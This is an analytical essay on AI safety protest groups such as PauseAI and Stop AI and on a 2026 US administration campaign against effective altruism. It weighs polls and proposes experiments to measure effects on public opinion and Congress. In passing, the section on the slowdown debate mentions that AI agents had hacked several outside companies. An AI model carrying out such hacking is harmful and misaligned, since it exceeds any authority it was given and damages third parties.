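AI safety now has a radical flank too. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) notes that people in the field traditionally worked from the inside, with AI companies and think tanks. It compares the newer group Stop AI to Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion, two British climate groups known for disruption.

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI, the older of the two main protest groups, in the Netherlands in May 2023. It wants a halt to the most advanced AI and forbids its members to break the law. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that its largest funder is the Future of Life Institute, whose open letter inspired the name PauseAI. PauseAI says it has spent only about $600,000 since it started and has an organised presence in more than 15 countries.

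Stop AI broke away from PauseAI in 2024 because its founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, wanted to use civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," Holly Elmore, who runs the separate organisation PauseAI US, told Goldman. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reports that police arrested three Stop AI protesters for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices, and that the group has been extremely hostile to the rest of the AI safety field.

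The tactics have since spread. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours in August 2026 before they were removed. The same month, IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026) reported that Wynd Kaufmyn, who had locked OpenAI's doors, was the first person to go to jail over an anti-AI protest.

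These actions are fairly mild compared with those in the experiments. Locking a company's doors is closer to occupying an office than to throwing stones, and it inconveniences the company rather than commuters. Faunalytics' *Do Protests Need To Make Sense To Make Money?* describes researchers who rate protests by "action logic", or how directly the action relates to the complaint. Blocking an AI company's entrance has a lot of action logic, unlike throwing soup at a painting to protest against climate change, which has very little. Social Change Lab found no drop in support for climate policies when Just Stop Oil blockaded oil depots earlier in 2022, and thought this was partly because the blockades disrupted ordinary people less.

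The worst publicity came from violence that both groups condemned. In November 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to shelter in place after callers told police that Kirchner had threatened to murder people at its offices. He had disappeared after allegedly assaulting another leader of Stop AI during an argument in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. In April 2026, someone tried to firebomb Sam Altman's home. According to PauseAI, the 20-year-old suspect had posted 34 messages on its public chat server, none of which explicitly called for violence. Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would.

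Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who tracks the funding of AI safety groups, told Goldman that nobody should be surprised when people who keep hearing that extinction is imminent turn to extreme action. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, said it is too easy to conflate groups that want regulation with people who want to destroy technology. He thought that ignoring such groups' concerns could itself feed extremism. Two cases are too few to show which of them is right about the causes of violence. They also disagree about whether the public should see one movement or several. According to Simpson and colleagues, whether radicals help or harm moderates depends on which of these the public sees.

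The AI groups are in a weaker position than Friends of the Earth was, because they are harder to tell apart. Over 90% of British adults said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, and Friends of the Earth has been well known for decades, so people could easily distinguish the two. Few people are likely to know the difference between PauseAI and Stop AI, whose names are nearly the same and whose founders once campaigned together. Social Change Lab suggested that radicals may help moderates most in large movements, where the differences between groups are clearer.

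Stop AI's aims are as radical as its tactics, and in the American experiments that combination helped moderate groups less. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics raised support for the moderate group by 0.42 points when the radical group had moderate aims, but by only 0.05 when its aims were radical. The climate experiment showed a similar but weaker pattern, and both differences could be due to chance.

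MIRI has a radical aim, a worldwide shutdown of advanced AI development, but pursues it with books and briefings. Radical aims alone did little for moderates in these experiments, so the results don't support some people's hope that such demands make milder rules look reasonable. MIRI might still change what politicians are willing to discuss.

### What the coverage has done to other AI safety groups

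No survey or experiment appears to have measured how news about Stop AI, or about the attack on Altman's home, changed opinions of other AI safety groups. The direct evidence is mostly anecdotal. Elmore was travelling to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened. When she landed, she faced questions about a man she had never worked with. She said she had gone back and forth between work she was proud of and being "really smeared". Valerie Sizemore, a current leader of Stop AI, said some members were anxious about being associated with the attack.

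Two opinion polls show no sign that the cause suffered. About as many Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly in late September 2026 as in February, before the attack, the occupation and the jailing. But the online panic about AI that September could have hidden a small loss of support, and neither poll measured opinion of any organisation.

The protests have not shrunk either. PauseAI had called a London march of 300 people the largest AI safety protest to date. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, put its rally on November 21, 2026, at around 1,000, although Anadolu's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* said only that hundreds had marched in London that weekend. Growing alarm about AI probably explains more of this than publicity about the groups does.

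More established organisations have also been willing to join protests. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners for a protest on October 20, 2026, including the union National Nurses United, the consumer group Public Citizen and the Women's March, alongside a group called Stop the AI Race. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) covered that day's rally outside OpenAI's headquarters. A nurses' union would have had good reason to stay away if the violence had made the whole subject toxic, though the list wouldn't include any organisations that did stay away for that reason.

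An experiment could measure the effect fairly cheaply. Researchers could show one group a report on the attack that mentions PauseAI, show a second group the same report without the mention, and have a third read about something else. All three groups would then rate PauseAI and a conventional organisation that wants companies to test their AI models. To detect an effect as large as the one in the American climate experiment, each group would need about 820 people. Half the participants should give their ratings a few weeks later rather than immediately, because Berger and colleagues' work suggests that people may by then remember the name PauseAI but forget why they had heard it.

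The public may soon find it harder to tell the groups apart. On December 5, 2026, Extinction Rebellion and a group called Pull the Plug UK led hundreds of people through London behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, according to Mills. Some Britons who have never heard of PauseAI will now apply their opinion of Extinction Rebellion to anyone who marches against AI.

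## The Trump administration's campaign against effective altruism in 2026

In September 2026, Trump administration officials began attacking effective altruism by name while arguing against slowing AI development. Few of the administration's supporters had heard of the movement, so many of them would have first learned of it from an attack. Polls since then show that Democrats are much more worried about AI than Republicans are. But much of that gap seems to predate the attacks, and the little evidence on effective altruism's reputation can't show whether the attacks changed it.

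### A slowdown, a hoax and a meme

The argument started inside the AI industry. In the second week of September, just after Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic, Dario Amodei published a long essay asking the top American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed the idea. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also called for a slowdown. AI agents had recently hacked several outside companies, which gave the public an example of what these men were worried about.

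President Trump rejected their warnings almost at once. On September 14, he told Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, that "the robots will not be taking over" and that "the whole thing is a hoax", as Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. On social media, Trump likened fears of AI to "Russiagate" and his impeachments.

The same day, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Scribner reports that Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the ideology behind effective altruism and AI safety was "deep-rooted" and "pretty dystopian". David Sacks repeated his charge that groups linked to effective altruism belong to a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

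Forlini also quotes Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, who accused effective altruism of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission". Forlini gives no date for the remark, which concerns the armed forces more than human extinction and may come from the administration's quarrels with Anthropic earlier in the year.

Semafor's *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026), published on September 17, described the posts as the administration's own work and the administration as casting effective altruists "as the enemy". At least part of the campaign came from the Pentagon, whose DoWCTO account published the "Americanism" post and shared Michael's Fox News interview.

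The administration's main concern was AI policy. It feared losing ground to China, and according to Forlini it also worried that a slowdown could sink a stock market that AI companies had pushed up. Effective altruists were a convenient target because it is easier to make Republicans dislike them than to persuade Republicans that engineers can control AI. Most effective altruists are unlike Trump's voters. In a 2024 survey of the movement, 70% leaned left, 69% were men and the average age was 32. Some also want open borders.

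### Who wrote the memo

*Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that a memo criticizing effective altruists began circulating inside the White House in the week of September 21. Curi and Caputo, who obtained the memo for Axios, write that its author was a Trump political adviser who doesn't work there. The memo therefore shows what an ally wanted White House staff to think, and isn't a statement of government policy. The news agency AFP made it sound like an official document in an article eNCA carried in November, which said "a White House memo" had accused effective altruists of preferring "shrimp over families".

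The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it prefers foreigners to citizens, future people to the living and "possible machine minds" to Americans. These claims distort what effective altruists believe. Many think a stranger abroad matters as much as a neighbour, but the adviser claimed they think the stranger matters more. Pirate Wires had made a similar attack in July. Its essay began by saying that readers value their own daughter's smile more than a distant stranger's, and it accused effective altruists of treating that preference as an evolutionary defect.

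Much of the memo is about Amodei. The adviser named him among the people who "built" the movement's network, and described his sister Daniela's role at Anthropic and her marriage to Holden Karnofsky as "The Anthropic knot". The memo also mentions Sam Bankman-Fried, and it brings up abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds" without directly tying Amodei to any of the three. A hurried reader might well think Amodei holds all these views, although he has said in interviews that he isn't a member of the movement.

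The choice of Amodei had at least as much to do with politics as with effective altruism. Altman, Hassabis and Musk had also asked for a slowdown, and Scribner notes that Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. But sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's surrogates saw Amodei as an easy foil because of his politics and his focus on safety. Months earlier, White House officials had advised against a meeting between Trump and Amodei because, as one of them put it, "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump.

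Curi and Caputo thought the attacks might worry investors, since Anthropic was about to go public. The company still listed in November at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion. The attacks may have lowered that figure, but they didn't stop investors from buying shares.

### Cults, cartels and the century's biggest idea

The attacks led to a great deal of writing about effective altruism, some of it hostile. The New York Post called the movement a "wacky cult", and the Daily Caller called it a cartel. Other outlets responded by explaining what effective altruism is. Scribner's article would have been a fairly kind introduction for someone who had only seen the post about Americanism. It described effective altruism as using data to decide where time and money can do the most good, and mentioned malaria and farm animals before AI.

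The Economist published *How effective altruism conquered the world* on October 1, and used its cover to call the movement this century's biggest idea. Effective altruists were pleased, although the magazine had also called the idea dangerous.

The attention spread abroad and lasted into December. In late November, the French journal Le Grand Continent published Puel's explainer, a half-hour read on what its subtitle calls the most influential and least known philosophy of the AI revolution. The same week, Jacobin reported that Manifund, which raises money for the movement's causes, had hired Caroline Ellison, the convicted former head of Bankman-Fried's hedge fund. On December 5, Scharpf, an economist who founded a health enterprise, wrote in Fortune that effective altruists hadn't invented cost-effective philanthropy.

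Some of this coverage had causes other than the administration's attacks. In November, Anthropic's listing and Netflix's series about Bankman-Fried also gave editors reasons to commission articles. To measure how much coverage the attacks caused, researchers would have to count articles by day and look for a jump after September 14 but before November.

Hostile posts on social media are an even worse guide to public opinion, because some of the posters may be paid. In Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, Dowdell reports that more than 80 influencers on X had likely been paid to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry, including attacks on "AI doomers". Most disclosed nothing. One post was labelled an advertisement and named Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen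 and Ben Horowitz. These campaigns had been running for more than a year, so they began long before the administration's, and Dowdell's findings don't show that the government paid for any posts.

### What a party cue can do

A party cue is a politician's signal to supporters about which side of an issue is theirs. People can't study every issue, so they often adopt the opinion of someone they already trust. Suppose the president calls a treaty on fishing rights a terrible deal. A supporter who has never thought about fishing may then oppose the treaty, and an opponent of the president may start to like it, just because the president criticized it. The cue will have much less effect on a fisherman, who already had a view, and none on someone who never heard it.

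Hardly anyone had an opinion of effective altruism, as with the fishing treaty. In the latest surveys, from spring 2025, only about 1% of American adults could clearly describe it. The administration's cues should therefore strongly influence people who hear them. But many won't have heard them, and others may have heard Trump call AI fears a hoax without noticing that his officials also blamed effective altruism.

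The attacks could have had at least four different effects on the movement's standing.

| Prediction | Number who know the movement | Republicans' opinion of it | Democrats' opinion of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan division | Rises | Worsens | Stays the same or improves |
| Sympathy for the target | Rises | Stays the same or improves | Improves |
| Awareness only | Rises | Stays the same | Stays the same |
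| No effect | Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays the same |

Democrats could come to like the movement more whether the campaign divided opinion by party or created sympathy across parties, so only Republicans' answers can show which happened. A survey of students at elite universities, for example, would include few Republicans, and researchers could easily mistake division for sympathy.

Researchers can measure any change against a baseline from spring 2025, before any official had mentioned the movement. Among people who hadn't heard of effective altruism, 67% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans liked Rethink Priorities' description of it. That 17-point gap was up from 14 points the year before. If the attacks divided people by party, the same description should now produce a much larger gap. Detecting a fall among Republicans from 50% to 40% would take only about 385 Republicans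 in each survey, because respondents don't need to have heard of the movement.

Surveys should now record whether respondents have heard of the attacks. A Republican who has seen the "Americanism" post may recognise the name "effective altruism", so a survey that describes the movement only to people who haven't heard of it would leave that person out. Researchers could avoid this problem with an experiment that gives every Republican respondent the same description and tells a random half that the Trump administration opposes the movement. This would show how much learning of the administration's opposition affects Republicans' views of the movement, but not how many had already heard about it.

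### Majority support, but among whom?

On October 20, Singer replied to the attacks by contrasting the president's unpopularity with effective altruism's "majority support" among people familiar with its tenets. His source for the majority support was The Economist's article. This is the most prominent poll result on effective altruism since the campaign began, but it is less favorable to the movement than it seems.

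Singer doesn't give the question, the number of people who answered it or a breakdown by party. If the pollster only asked people whether they were familiar with effective altruism, most of those who said yes probably weren't. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* makes this objection to YouGov's 2023 poll, in which 22% claimed familiarity. People who only think they know the movement would mostly be reacting to the pleasant sound of the words "effective" and "altruism".

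The pollster may instead have explained the ideas before asking what people thought of them. In that case, the result is comparable to the 57% who liked Rethink Priorities' description in 2025. It measures how appealing the ideas are when presented well, rather than the movement's reputation just after its members were called a cult.

In 2025, 65–70% of people who knew the effective altruism movement viewed it positively. Support in this group could have fallen by about 15 points and still be a majority. Even a perfectly accurate poll that found majority support would therefore not be enough to show that the attacks had failed.

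The party split matters most for testing whether people followed the administration's cue. In a poll with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, 60% support overall could mean 60% in each party, or 80% among Democrats and 40% among Republicans. In the second case, the administration would have largely got what it wanted.

Singer argued in his reply that effective altruists had warned about AI long before it was fashionable, and that the recent hacks had proved them right. One commenter, Paul Shapiro, agreed with him that the attacks were in bad faith. Another, Vasant Dhar, thought that the effective altruists running technology companies confuse people by alternating between promises of utopia and warnings. The reply may have won the movement some sympathy, but it is hard to tell from Singer's readers, because they chose to subscribe to a philosopher who helped inspire it.

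### Curiosity and conference tickets

Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that "we're on an up right now" and pointed to attendance at the movement's New York conference in mid-October. Some people may have come because of the attacks, which had begun about a month earlier. But the Centre's programmes were already growing in 2025, and if that growth continued, a good turnout would be expected even without the attacks.

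The Centre could learn more from its application forms. If the attacks brought people in, an unusually high share of applicants should have first heard of effective altruism that autumn. Knowing their politics would also help. A hundred new applicants who came because they dislike Trump would be welcome at a conference, but they would make the movement, which already leans heavily to the left, look more partisan.

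Search data could show how long the curiosity lasted. After FTX collapsed, total searches for effective altruism returned to normal within about four months, but hostile search terms stayed common for longer. If that pattern repeats, the attacks will have done little to raise awareness in the long term, and people who look up the movement will keep coming across the word "cult".

A proper awareness survey would be more useful now than at any time since 2022. If the share of adults who can describe effective altruism has tripled, from 1% to 3%, two surveys of about 770 people each would have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. An ordinary-sized survey could therefore test whether the attacks had made the movement well known, but it couldn't rule out a small effect.

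### Whether the attacks made people more afraid of AI

Forlini suggests that the campaign backfired. She writes that anti-AI sentiment "seems to have grown" since the campaign began, and cites Politico's finding that 63% of Americans see at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

The poll's dates make it poor evidence for this. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), the polling firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults online from September 13 to 15. The Department of War posted its meme on the 14th, so some people answered before the campaign had started, and the rest had at most a day or two to hear about it. Forlini, Landymore and The Express Tribune give no earlier result for the same question, so the poll can't show that anything grew.

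Public First could learn a little more from its data by comparing people who answered on the first day with those who answered later. If the answers came in evenly, about 690 people answered before the post and 1,380 on the same day or after it. The comparison would reliably detect only a difference of about six points or more. It also couldn't separate the effect of the attacks from that of the warnings that prompted them, since Amodei's essay was only a day old when the poll began. The hacks, Coxon's resignation and the essay are more obvious reasons to worry about AI than a government meme about Americanism.

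The poll is still useful as a measure of opinion when the campaign started. The 63% consists of 17% who thought it "almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. Overall, 48% wanted to pause development and 31% wanted to continue. Among 2024 Trump voters, 44% wanted a pause and 40% wanted to continue. The president was therefore taking a position that his own voters hadn't settled on, and party cues can influence voters most in that situation.

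About half of respondents thought that AI leaders meant their warnings, while only 26% thought the warnings were marketing. This made it harder to convince people that the warnings were a hoax.

Later polls suggest that the administration didn't win the general argument. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Ortutay and Sanders report that in the AP-NORC poll from late September, slightly fewer than half of adults thought it highly important for the government to compete with China, the administration's main reason for opposing a slowdown. About eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control.

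Two thirds of adults in that poll also disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but this isn't strong evidence that the campaign failed, because most of them probably disapprove of his presidency in general. Singer puts Trump's overall net approval at minus 26 points (for example, 36% approving and 62% disapproving).

### Democrats and Republicans move apart

The best evidence that people took cues from their party is the gap between the parties on AI itself, which was larger in surveys from September than in one from late spring. However, the surveys asked different questions, and some compared liberals with conservatives rather than Democrats with Republicans.

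| When | Question | Democrats or liberals | Republicans or conservatives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 42% | 45% | −3 |
| May–June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| By mid-September 2026 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 61% | 44% | 17 |
| September 13–15, 2026 | At least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity | 70% | 60% | 10 |
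| September 18–21, 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Late September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |

The fourth row compares Kamala Harris voters with Trump voters. The fifth comes from YouGov's report on an Economist/YouGov (2026) poll of 1,401 registered voters.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the question. Politico's poll alone could support a gap of ten points or of none, because Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to call AI's destruction of humanity "almost certain". The last three rows are therefore not enough to conclude that the gap more than doubled in the week after the attacks began.

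The first and third rows are the most informative because they come from the same question. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose by 19 points between 2023 and 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed. YouGov had published this by September 15, one day after the Department of War's post, so the campaign can't have caused a gap that pollsters had already measured.

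Conservatives and liberals saw the same chatbots and the same news for three years, but an older party cue may have kept conservatives' concern about AI from rising as liberals' did, perhaps Trump's general enthusiasm for AI or his alliance with the companies that build it. Liberals may also have become more worried because they associate AI with Trump and with billionaires they dislike. The poll fits both explanations, and neither requires anyone to have heard of effective altruism.

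Trump called AI fears a hoax on the same day that his officials attacked effective altruists, which makes it hard to measure the effect of the campaign as a whole. A Republican who stopped worrying about AI may have been following the president without knowing who effective altruists are. To separate the two effects, researchers could randomly show Republicans Trump's remark, the attack on effective altruism, both or neither, and then ask how worried they are about AI. If seeing both reduced worry no more than seeing the remark alone, AI safety groups would have little reason to think that their association with effective altruism lost them Republican support.

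A weekly poll would be the best way to date the change without an experiment. If The Economist and YouGov had asked voters in the weeks before September 14 whether AI's risks were very serious, a sudden drop just after that date in the share of Republicans saying yes, with no drop among independents, would suggest that the campaign or Trump's remarks were responsible. A gradual decline since the spring would suggest an earlier cause.

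### What it did to Congress

Legislators may matter more than any of these voters, because a few dozen of them could decide whether Congress passes an AI law. Forlini reports that some people worry the attacks could disrupt the agreement that was quietly forming on AI rules. This is plausible, but there is little public evidence of whether it has happened.

Democrats and Republicans had common ground on AI that the campaign could erode. That July, a Democrat and a Republican had each introduced an AI bill on the same day, and Curi and Caputo still described AI safety as a bipartisan concern on September 24, ten days into the campaign. In February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans.

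That support seems to have survived the first two weeks of attacks. Quinnipiac University reported on September 30 that 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies. If about 30% of respondents were Republicans, slightly more than half of those Republicans would have been in favour even if everyone who didn't support the standards was a Republican. A Republican senator who backs such standards is therefore not obviously defying the voters, but may be defying the president and primary voters.

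Legislators with the least to lose spoke up most readily. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quotes Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen as saying that "we need to pump the brakes" until there are rules, including mandatory safeguards and testing. His remarks appeared two days after the campaign began and show that it didn't silence Democrats. Since nobody expected it to, a similar statement from a Republican would be much better evidence that the campaign hadn't silenced legislators.

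Some Democrats also have reasons to avoid the movement, so the administration's attacks don't make every Democrat an ally. One Democratic donor told Curi and Caputo that what effective altruists believe "is crazy. And it's dangerous." The donor had invested in an AI company, so the remark may reflect the views of investors more than those of Democrats.

The attacks probably discourage Republicans from working with particular organisations more than from supporting particular policies. A Republican congressman who wants companies to test their AI models before release can defend that at home as common sense. But if a reporter asks why a group with money from effective altruists helped him write the bill, he has a problem that he didn't have in August. The easiest solution is to keep the bill and stop working with the group.

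So a count of bills and sponsors might miss most of the damage. It would still be worth making, with Democrats as a comparison group, since the hacks and the midterm elections affected both parties. If Republicans added their names to AI safety bills at half the rate of Democrats before September 14 and at a quarter of the rate afterwards, something probably put them off. But the count wouldn't show whether a congressman wrote a bill with an AI safety group or after cutting the group off.

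AI safety groups have better evidence in their own calendars. They know how many Republican offices met with them in the three months before the attacks and the three months after, how many meetings those offices cancelled, and whether staff asked who paid for their work. Groups that have never taken money from effective altruists would make a good comparison. If Republicans became just as reluctant to meet with them, the problem is Trump's position on AI, and different donors wouldn't help.
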